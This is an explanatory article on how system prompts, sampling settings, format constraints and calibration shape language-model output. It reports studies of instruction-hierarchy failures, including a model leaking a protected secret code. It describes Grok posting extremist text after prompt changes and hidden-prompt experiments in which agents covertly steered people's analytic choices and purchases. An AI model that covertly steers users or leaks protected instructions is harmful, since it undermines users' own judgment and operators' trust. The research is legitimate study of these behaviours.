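| Model | Plain rule | Reinforced rule | Reinforced rule and set refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
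| GLM 5 | 80.1% | 99.1% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

An operator can therefore get much of the benefit of a better-trained model by adding a sentence or two. To pass, a model had to keep the rule and also give the prescribed refusal, so DeepSeek V3.1's drop in the last column may come from failing to give that refusal rather than from breaking the rule more often.

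### Many rules and long conversations

Real system prompts contain more than one rule. Even if a model followed each of 100 independent rules 99% of the time, it would follow all of them in only 37% of its answers.

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues used IFScale to test how the number of instructions affects whether models follow them. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included a list of required words, and lengthened the list in steps up to 500. With 500 words, the best model included about 68% of them. Some reasoning models stayed nearly perfect until the list passed a certain length and then declined, whereas weaker models lost accuracy early. Models tended to omit words later in the list more often than those near the start. Including a word is about the simplest instruction possible, and the 500 instructions didn't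 contradict each other, so models could start failing at a much lower number when a system prompt is full of conditions and exceptions. However, the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well handle more.

Long conversations also weaken a system prompt. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of dialogue. A model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one, and they attributed the drift to the system prompt receiving a smaller share of that attention as the conversation grew.

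The problem persists in newer models. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, a system prompt of about ten rules, one of which was to respond only in English. Later in the conversation, the user asked it to rewrite its previous response in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange preceded this request, and never when eight did.

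Yet when the researchers asked the model whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, its accuracy was nearly perfect at every length. The share-of-attention explanation is incomplete if a model can find the rule on request and still fail to apply it unprompted. The fall to zero came from one artificial rule in one model, so it is not a typical rate. In a broader test, the researchers inserted up to eight exchanges into *IHEval*'s conflicts. Three newer models also broke formatting rules more often as the distance grew, but Gemma's overall failure rate stayed fairly low.

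Kariyappa and Suh used the models' written reasoning to find where each failure began. A model may overlook an instruction, notice both instructions but rank them wrongly, or rank them correctly in its reasoning and still write an answer that breaks the rule. With no inserted conversation, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked formatting instructions wrongly, but it increasingly overlooked the system's rule as the inserted conversation grew longer.

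In the strangest of these failures, the model reasons correctly and then gives a wrong answer. In one example, the system prompt told the model not to reveal a secret code, "noragrets", and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, then included it in the pseudocode. Written reasoning is not a perfect record of what a model computes, but here the answer plainly contradicts the reasoning.

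Because models are better at spotting a conflict than at acting on it, the researchers had each model check itself. In one version, a second run of the model reads the conversation while the first drafts an answer. If it finds a conflict, the program discards the draft, inserts a warning and starts again. This increased the median response time by 17% on requests without conflicts. In the other version, the model finishes its draft, checks it against the system prompt and rewrites it if necessary, which increased the median response time by 48%. Checking the draft reduced violations of formatting rules by 81–99% across Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

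Placing a fixed reminder of the hierarchy after the user's message also cut these violations sharply, with almost no overhead. The reminder was less dependable for secrets and access rules, where it sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 perform worse. Even the full checks left many of that model's failures uncorrected, often because the check approved a refusal that quoted the protected phrase.

### What one operator can do with a few lines

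Most conversations contain nothing that conflicts with the system prompt, and its influence in them can be very large. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation early that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require review before employees could change them and monitor the bot around the clock.

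On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had added outdated instructions to the prompt for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions with parts removed to find the lines responsible. It singled out the instructions to speak bluntly and not fear offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in the threads it joined.

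None of those lines is an instruction to write antisemitic text. But if a prompt is evidence about what kind of text comes next, an instruction to match the tone of an extremist thread is strong evidence that more extremist text will follow. xAI's explanation is convenient for the company, since a bad line in a prompt is easier to fix than a badly trained model. Grok's training may have made it unusually responsive to such lines, and outsiders can't check this from xAI's explanation.

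Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, with entries going back to July 2024. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the prompts supply information such as the current date and encourage habits such as putting code in Markdown. The prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 went through three versions between September 2025 and January 2026, while the model's name stayed the same. These prompts do not apply to Anthropic's developer interface. A company that builds on Claude writes its own system prompt, and its customers usually can't read it.

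*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment on how such an unseen prompt can affect the people who work with a model. The three researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, recruited 50 professionals who estimate causes and effects from data. Participants had about an hour to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

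The analysis required four decisions with two defensible options each. One example, from Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), is whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A hidden system prompt gave the agent these preferences, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study. The same prompt told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

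Across four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favored the other side. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

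The agent's preference about the recommendation itself had a weaker effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. An operator may therefore influence a conclusion more by biasing the steps that lead to it than by arguing for it openly. Herdağdelen and colleagues label that analysis exploratory, so it needs to be repeated. KIberblick also points out that they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though this flaw could hardly produce an effect as large as the one on the four decisions.

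Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes the task as fairly low in stakes and neutral in values, and suspects that people would resist more when a matter is important to them. In another trial, Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisors about purchases and personal problems. Some of the advisors had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisors shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Most participants still called them helpful. These scenarios were also hypothetical, so the trial doesn't settle whether people would resist more when the stakes are higher.

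Lasser also considers using the same influence openly. A company could put its stated values into the system prompt of every agent its employees use, and citizens could vote on parts of a government's prompt. Lasser warns that this might make decisions too uniform, so that one mistake would spread everywhere.

Governments have begun to treat system prompts as something they can regulate. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) examines a US executive order on "woke AI" in federal agencies and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which refer to system prompts. It also reviews 287 research papers and finds contradictory claims about what system prompts achieve. For example, some studies report fewer unsafe outputs, while others find that models don't reliably act on the values a prompt states. Neumann and colleagues conclude that rules about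 the text of prompts may give regulators a false sense of control over how models behave. Some prompts would also tell an inspector more than others. Anyone who read the system prompt in Anthropic's experiment would have seen the agent's bias at once, but few people would have predicted "MechaHitler" from an instruction to match the tone of a post.

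## Sampling settings and format constraints

An instruction in a system prompt changes how likely different answers are, but a program that edits the model's probabilities before drawing a token can make an answer impossible, because the edit takes effect after the model has finished computing. These edits need no second model, and most take almost no extra computation. However, nearly all of them work on one token at a time, and most qualities people want in an answer, such as accuracy, are not properties of single tokens.

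### Editing the next-token distribution

Temperature divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 0.5$ every gap between logits doubles, so a token that was 2.72 times as likely as another becomes 7.39 times as likely. Temperatures above 1 narrow the gaps. Logits can't be divided by zero, so at a temperature of 0 the software picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

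Truncation rules remove unlikely tokens and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Top-k keeps the *k* likeliest tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction *m* of the likeliest token's:

$$p_i \ge m \cdot p_{\max}$$

In the earlier example with four tokens, A has a probability of 0.61, B 0.22, C 0.14 and D 0.03. A top-p of 0.8 keeps only A and B, whose probabilities add up to 0.83. A min-p of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.061, a tenth of A's probability, so it keeps A, B and C and removes D.

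Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A common version changes the logit of a token that has appeared $c_i$ times, where $c_i$ is at least 1, to

$$z_i' = z_i - f c_i - s$$

The frequency penalty $f$ grows with each use, while the presence penalty $s$ applies once. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues introduced another version with their CTRL model, dividing the logit of a token already used by a constant greater than 1. Dividing a negative logit would make the token more likely, so later software such as Hugging Face's Transformers library multiplies negative logits instead. Division also makes the penalty change when the same amount is added to every logit, even though the probabilities stay the same. Dividing by 1.25 takes 0.4 off A's logit of 2.0, but would take off 1.4 if all four logits were 5 higher.

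Logit bias adds a user-chosen number $b_i$ to one token's logit, so that $z_i' = z_i + b_i$. A bias of −100 effectively bans the token. The table shows what each setting does to the four tokens.

| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Top-k of 2, or top-p of 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
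| Min-p of 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Both penalties at 0.5, after A has appeared twice | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Bias of −100 on A | 0 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Two programs with identical settings can produce noticeably different text if they apply those settings in a different order. If a program applies min-p of 0.1 and then a temperature of 2, it removes D. If it applies the temperature first, D's probability rises to 0.10, well above the new threshold of 0.043, so D stays.

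### What the settings control

Logit bias lets the user control individual tokens rather than whole words. "Refund" may have separate tokens with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and the model can also spell it from smaller pieces. Even if the word were completely banned, the model could still write "your money back". Repetition penalties are even less precise, since they apply equally whether the model is stuck in a loop or needs a word again. If "the" has appeared 40 times, a frequency penalty of only 0.1 subtracts 4 from its logit and divides its odds by about 55.

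None of these settings gives the model new knowledge. Suppose a model gives a wrong date a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the wrong date's probability to 0.69, and at 0 the model gives the wrong date every time. Lowering the temperature improves accuracy only when the correct answer is already the most likely one. Otherwise, it makes errors more consistent, which users can easily mistake for reliability.

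Raising the temperature adds less variety than its reputation suggests. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso in Chile when asked for a random city. They studied 14 models and traced the lack of variety to the shape of the next-token distribution and the order in which it ranks tokens. A few good tokens hold nearly all the probability, and the other good ones are in a long tail with many bad ones. A higher temperature moves probability into the tail, where much of it goes to bad tokens because there are so many. Cutting off the tail doesn't solve this, because good tokens don't reliably rank above bad ones.

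Banayeeanzade and colleagues separated errors in ranking tokens from errors in placing the cutoff by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random US state. They set one cutoff rule using the number of valid tokens at each step, but not their identities. This rule achieved perfect validity and perfect variety, so the model had ranked the tokens correctly, and top-k, top-p and min-p had failed only because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. The same rule did worse on random digits, where the model's ranking was also wrong.

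In another test they tuned each rule to give the most variety while keeping validity at 80% or more. On a measure of how much outputs differed in meaning, top-k scored 0.33, min-p scored 0.29, and top-p and sampling with no cutoff both scored 0.25. The spread around each score was larger than 0.1, so this is weak evidence for preferring one rule to another. A filter that admitted only tokens already judged valid scored 0.40, even though it acted on just the first two tokens.

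Small losses of valid continuations also compound over an answer. If a cutoff discards a fifth of them at each of ten steps, only 11% of the valid ten-step sequences remain reachable. Chat formatting reduces variety further. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the role markers in a chat template made a model's answers more alike, even at high temperature.

### The dispute over min-p

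Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p to get variety at high temperature without nonsense. In one example, the prompt ends "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of", and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, which falls to 34.4% at a temperature of 3. Top-p then still admits "water" and "a", but min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight" because its cutoff rises with the top token's probability. After "The battle that ensued", where many words would fit, the cutoff is lower and min-p keeps a wide choice.

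The paper was the 18th-highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. At a temperature of 1.5, the small model Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At a temperature of 3, it scored 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with top-p on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

These gaps are less impressive than they look. GPQA questions have four options, so 24.6% is about what guessing would achieve. On GSM8K, both rules did best at a temperature of 0.7, the lowest in the main comparison, where top-p scored 36.1% and min-p 35.2%. Min-p clearly limits the loss of accuracy at very high temperatures, but a user who wants correct answers can avoid that loss by choosing a lower temperature.

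Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, disputed nearly all of the evidence for min-p. Nguyen and colleagues had left the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of those collected, out of their human evaluation. They had also pooled every condition, including one with a badly chosen top-p setting, into one significance test. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests on the high-diversity conditions, min-p came out ahead in five, and in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. They also found that the reported creative-writing results used the better of two scores for min-p and the worse of two for top-p. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew a claim that 54,000 code repositories used min-p after it turned out to rest on a text search for "min-p".

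Schaeffer and colleagues then compared truncation rules on GSM8K, using nine models in base and instruction-tuned versions, 31 temperatures and six cutoffs per rule. When every rule got the same amount of tuning, min-p did about as well as the others. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p had an advantage on 2 of 12 models.

Nguyen and colleagues have added the missing scores and run a second human study, which they consider confirmation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p's advantage in the new study appears at temperatures where all the rules score worse than they do at lower ones. Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare rules at the same temperature or each at its best. Nguyen and colleagues defend fixed temperatures because people commonly pick one and keep it. But people can also pick a different one, so comparing each rule at its best is more useful,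 and that comparison gives little reason to prefer min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their conclusion to the evidence they examined. Their own large comparison used only maths problems, which are a poor test of a method meant for creative writing.

### Sharpening whole answers

Low temperature favours likely tokens, which is different from favouring likely answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1:

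$$P_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

Suppose an answer can start with *a*, which has one possible continuation, or with *b*, which has three equally likely ones. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities at each token, while power sampling with $\alpha = 2$ does the same to the probabilities of whole answers.

| Answer | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 | Power sampling, α = 2 |
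|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and its only continuation | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| *b* and any one of its continuations | 0.20 each | 0.23 each | 0.14 each |

The most likely answer becomes less likely at the low temperature because it doesn't start with *b*, the more likely first token. Karan and Du argue that this matters in reasoning, where an early step can look promising but lead only to poor continuations.

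The sum in the formula covers every possible answer, so no program can compute it. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. The program generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and regenerates everything after it. It replaces the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \; \frac{P(y')^\alpha \, q(y \mid y')}{P(y)^\alpha \, q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

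where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of generating the new text from the old one. This term corrects for the fact that the regeneration already favours some texts. After ten attempts the program adds the next block. Karan and Du used $\alpha = 4$, and a typical maths answer took 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

They compared the method with reinforcement learning (RL), which changes the weights by rewarding answers that an automatic checker accepts. The RL training used maths problems only. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

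| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to RL on maths and science and beat it on programming. But low temperature alone provided 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on maths, without any extra tokens. The largest margin over RL, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is misleading because RL had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

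Later tests were less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Power sampling gained 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 across three base models and stayed roughly 8 to 12 points below RL in most comparisons. On AIME, a much harder competition, it brought no consistent gain. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Power sampling favours probable text, and repetitive text is often very probable under a language model, so the method may well produce more of it.

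Forcing the model's first word was far simpler and did better on these problems. The RL-trained model began its answers with "Alright", so Zhang, Lu and colleagues made the base model begin with the same word. Its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RL. This method needs only prefilling or a large logit bias, but someone first has to discover which word helps.

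*Power-SMC* (2026) reports accuracy similar to earlier power sampling at 7 to 40 times the speed, using a population of partial answers instead of repeated regeneration. However, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that best-of-N, which keeps the top-scoring answer of several, often did as well or better. On GPQA with a Qwen base model, best-of-N scored 32.2% and Power-SMC scored 28.0%. Sharpening also reduces the variety among samples. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that this can hurt when a program combines several samples, for example by majority vote, because they may agree on the same mistake.

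### Reasoning effort and verbalized sampling

The strongest closed models no longer accept most of these settings, so their users need substitutes. The main substitute for accuracy is reasoning effort. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", depending on the model. It recommends "low" for drafting and customer support, and "xhigh" only if a developer's own tests show a benefit that justifies the delay. At any given level, the models still use fewer tokens on simpler tasks.

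The effort setting affects cost much more than temperature did. Hidden reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and developers pay for them as output. If a developer sets a low output limit, the model may reach it while still reasoning, and the developer pays for a response with no visible text. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. GPT-6 also lets developers raise the effort for one difficult step in a conversation and lower it afterwards.

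More reasoning can reasonably replace low temperature, since both are meant to make answers more dependable. It doesn't replace high temperature, because thinking longer doesn't make a model give different answers to the same question. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a change to the prompt to get more variety, which works through any text interface. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes with their probabilities, and a program can then pick one at random, with or without using the stated probabilities as weights. The user can also get more unusual results by asking for answers with probabilities below a threshold such as 0.10.

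Their explanation for the missing variety starts with the people who rate answers during training. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, raters gave higher overall scores to the text that a base model found more probable. If typical text earns a bonus of weight $\alpha$, and training penalises departures from the base model with strength $\beta$, the ideal trained model gives equally good answers probabilities proportional to

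$$P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Power sampling deliberately sharpens the distribution over whole answers in the same way. Sharpening may help with a maths problem that has one right answer, but with jokes it makes the model produce the most typical one at the expense of the others. Asking for a distribution of jokes changes what counts as a typical response, because a typical list of jokes contains several different ones.

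Verbalized sampling increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one piece at a time. After preference training, a Tulu model writing poems kept 23.8% of the base model's variety when asked directly and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. Larger models gained more, and raising the temperature as well improved results further. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a larger difference, in which 300 requests for a single travel destination produced two different places, while one request for a distribution produced 35.

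The contribution of the probabilities is less clear, since asking for a list also helps. On a scale from 1 to 4, human judges rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. The difference between lists and verbalized sampling was larger for poems, at 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities.

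The stated probabilities are also generated text, and they may differ from the model's logprobs. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, the average stated probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large training corpus. Such probabilities are useful for imitating what people write about, but a random number generator is better for a user who wants every state to be equally likely.

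### Forcing a format

Constrained decoding also removes tokens from the distribution, but it selects them using a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. Before each draw, a program works out which tokens could continue the text towards a valid ending and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. The result is called a mask.

Take the online shop that sorts messages into "refund", "replacement" and "delivery". Its grammar permits only a JSON object with the key "label" and one of those three values. With invented probabilities, and with tokens that conveniently match the pieces of the grammar, the steps look like this:

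| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.70, `{` 0.20, others 0.10 | `{` 1.00 |
| `{` | `"label"` 0.60, `"category"` 0.35, others 0.05 | `"label"` 1.00 |
| `{"label"` | `:` 0.98, others 0.02 | `:` 1.00 |
| `{"label":` | `"replacement"` 0.55, `"refund"` 0.25, `"exchange"` 0.15, `"delivery"` 0.05 | `"replacement"` 0.65, `"refund"` 0.29, `"delivery"` 0.06 |
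| `{"label":"replacement"` | `}` 0.90, `,` 0.10 | `}` 1.00 |

The grammar permits more than one token only in the fourth row. In every other row, the program could insert the single permitted token without running the model, which would save time.

Tokens rarely match the symbols of a grammar one to one. One token may contain both a bracket and a quotation mark, and another may be only the first half of "replacement". The program that enforces the format therefore has to test a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens against the grammar at every step. In 2023, Willard and Louf, who developed the Outlines library, showed how to prepare the lists of allowed tokens in advance for patterns with a fixed number of states. Nested JSON is harder because the program must track how many brackets are open. The XGrammar library, released in 2024, checks most tokens in advance and leaves only those that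 depend on the open brackets to be checked during generation.

The leading companies still offer constrained decoding, even though they have removed sampling settings. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer structured outputs, and GPT-6 supports them. With GPT-5, OpenAI also introduced tools whose input must follow a grammar that the developer supplies.

If the program applies the mask correctly and the model finishes its answer, the format is guaranteed to be valid. An answer that hits the token limit may stop halfway through an object. Valid JSON can still have the wrong content, such as `{"label":"refund"}` for a customer who asked for a new lamp. A narrow grammar can even force an error. If someone writes to the shop about a job, the model has to choose one of three wrong labels, and the output won't show that none of them fit. Adding "other" to the list would fix this, provided the model uses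 it.

### How a mask distorts the probabilities

A mask checks whether a token *can* lead to a valid answer, not how likely it is to do so. Suppose a travel company accepts only "San Diego" and "Los Angeles" as answers. Its model begins 90% of answers with "San", which is nearly always followed by "Francisco" and only 5% of the time by "Diego". The other 10% of answers begin with "Los" and always continue with "Angeles".

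Without a mask, the model would answer "San Diego" 4.5% of the time and "Los Angeles" 10% of the time. If the company discarded every other answer, 31% of the remainder would be "San Diego" and 69% "Los Angeles". With the mask, the model still starts with "San" 90% of the time, and "Diego" is then the only token allowed, so 90% of answers are "San Diego", even though it is less than half as likely as "Los Angeles" without the mask.

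Park and colleagues analysed this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). Let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step *t*. Masked decoding produces a valid answer $y$ with probability

$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

Masking divides the probabilities of valid answers by different numbers, whereas an undistorted method would divide them all by the same one. The divisor is smallest for answers that the mask had to force. It is 0.05 for "San Diego" and 1 for "Los Angeles". Park and colleagues' method records the dead ends that earlier samples reached and lowers the probability of the openings that led to them. Its output approaches the correct distribution as samples accumulate, but this can take a great many samples.

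*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula et al., 2025) builds several partial answers at once. Each time it adds a token sampled under the mask, it multiplies that answer's weight by $Z_t$, the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. It occasionally resamples the group in proportion to the weights, so promising answers get copied and those the mask forced into unlikely tokens tend to disappear.

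With ten partial answers in the travel example, nine would typically begin with "San" and one with "Los". After the second token, the nine have a weight of 0.05 each, or 0.45 together, and the one has a weight of 1. Redrawing in these proportions gives "San Diego" 31% of the time, which is the correct probability. But there is a 35% chance that all ten begin with "San", in which case reweighting cannot recover "Los Angeles". Larger groups reduce this risk but require more computation.

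The weights can also include checks that no grammar could express, such as whether a half-written program runs without an error. Loula and colleagues tested the method on data-science code, database queries, planning goals and molecule design. With it, small open models outperformed models more than eight times their size. Some of that improvement came from the extra checks, so correcting the distortion accounts for only part of it.

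### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. But strict formats sometimes helped with classification, presumably because they kept the model to the permitted labels.

The order of the output fields may explain part of the decline in performance under format constraints. "Let Me Speak Freely?" reports that on a task that involved joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. The model therefore committed to an answer before generating any reasoning, so the explanation could not improve it. JSON would have allowed the opposite order.

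The company behind Outlines, .txt, published a rebuttal later that year. It objected that the prompts for the structured and unstructured conditions differed, and that some of the structured prompts gave the model too little information about the task. When it reran three of the reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with better-matched prompts, the constrained version did slightly better on all of them. The company sells constrained decoding, so it has an interest in this result, but *JSONSchemaBench*, a 2025 comparison of constrained-decoding software by a different group, also found small improvements on reasoning tasks.

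A format can still limit a model if it leaves no room to write down intermediate steps. *CRANE* (Banerjee et al., 2025) shows formally that a very restrictive grammar reduces the range of problems a model can solve for this reason. Its method lets the model reason freely and applies the mask only to the parts that need a fixed form, which improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on symbolic reasoning tests. Developers can get much of this benefit by putting a free-text reasoning field before the answer field. Models that reason before they answer need this less, as long as the mask applies only to the visible answer.

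## Correcting biased answer probabilities

A format constraint can force the online shop's model to answer "refund", "replacement" or "delivery", but the model may still be biased towards one label whatever the customer writes. Some labels are more probable than others before the message has any effect, partly because they are more common words and partly because of the examples in the prompt. A program that can read logprobs can estimate this bias and remove it.

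### Where the bias comes from

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced the bias in GPT-3 to three sources. The first is the majority label, which the model predicts too often when it is more common among the prompt's examples. The second is recency, since labels near the end of the prompt have extra influence. After three positive film reviews and then one negative, a small version of GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half were. The third is word frequency, since the model favors labels whose names are common in its training data. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

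The majority effect is partly reasonable, because mostly positive examples in a prompt are some evidence that most reviews are positive. The recency effect is harder to defend. Reversing the order of two examples lowered the small model's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

Yet a strongly biased model may still distinguish the inputs well. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, but gave positive reviews higher probabilities than negative ones. Raising the cutoff for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have produced 94% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues used labelled reviews to find that cutoff, so they still needed a way to estimate it without labels.

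### Contextual calibration

Their method, contextual calibration, measures what the model answers when there is nothing to classify:

1. Keep the instructions and examples, but replace the real input with a content-free one, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label and rescale these to add up to 1. Call the result for label *j* $b_j$.
3. For each real input, divide the probability of each label, $p_j$, by $b_j$.
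4. Rescale the results to add up to 1 and choose the highest.

In one formula, the corrected probability is

$$q_j = \frac{p_j / b_j}{\sum_k p_k / b_k}$$

Suppose the shop uses only two labels, and the model gives these probabilities:

| | Refund | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "N/A" in place of a message | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A customer's message | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After dividing | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| After rescaling | 0.39 | 0.61 |

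The label changes from "refund" to "replacement". This makes sense because the message lowered the probability of "refund" from 0.70 to 0.60, so it was evidence against a refund. With two labels, the division has the same effect as raising the cutoff for "refund" from 0.5 to 0.7.

The correction takes very little computation. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs and reused the result for every real input with the same prompt. The table shows average accuracy for the largest GPT-3 with four examples. The spread is the standard deviation across five random choices of examples.

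| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 61.0% | 85.9% | 10.9 | 1.3 |
| Types of question | 60.2% | 69.7% | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Entailment (does one text follow from another?), three labels | 45.2% | 60.7% | 19.4 | 6.7 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 84.6% | 86.9% | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Film reviews | 93.6% | 94.3% | 3.3 | 1.0 |

The largest gain was on encyclopedia categories with no examples in the prompt, where accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. The spread usually fell, but it rose from 11.5 to 13.2 when the small model classified questions by type. The choice of content-free input also mattered. In one film-review test, "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, while "the man." raised it to 79.4%. It isn't obvious why "the man." would be more content-free than "the".

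### Other estimates of the bias

Later methods kept the basic correction but replaced "N/A" with something closer to the task. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied multiple-choice questions whose options can be any phrase. One question asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list, and "whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so a worse option such as "puddle" can score higher. Their score, domain-conditional PMI (pointwise mutual information), is

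$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{short domain phrase})}$$

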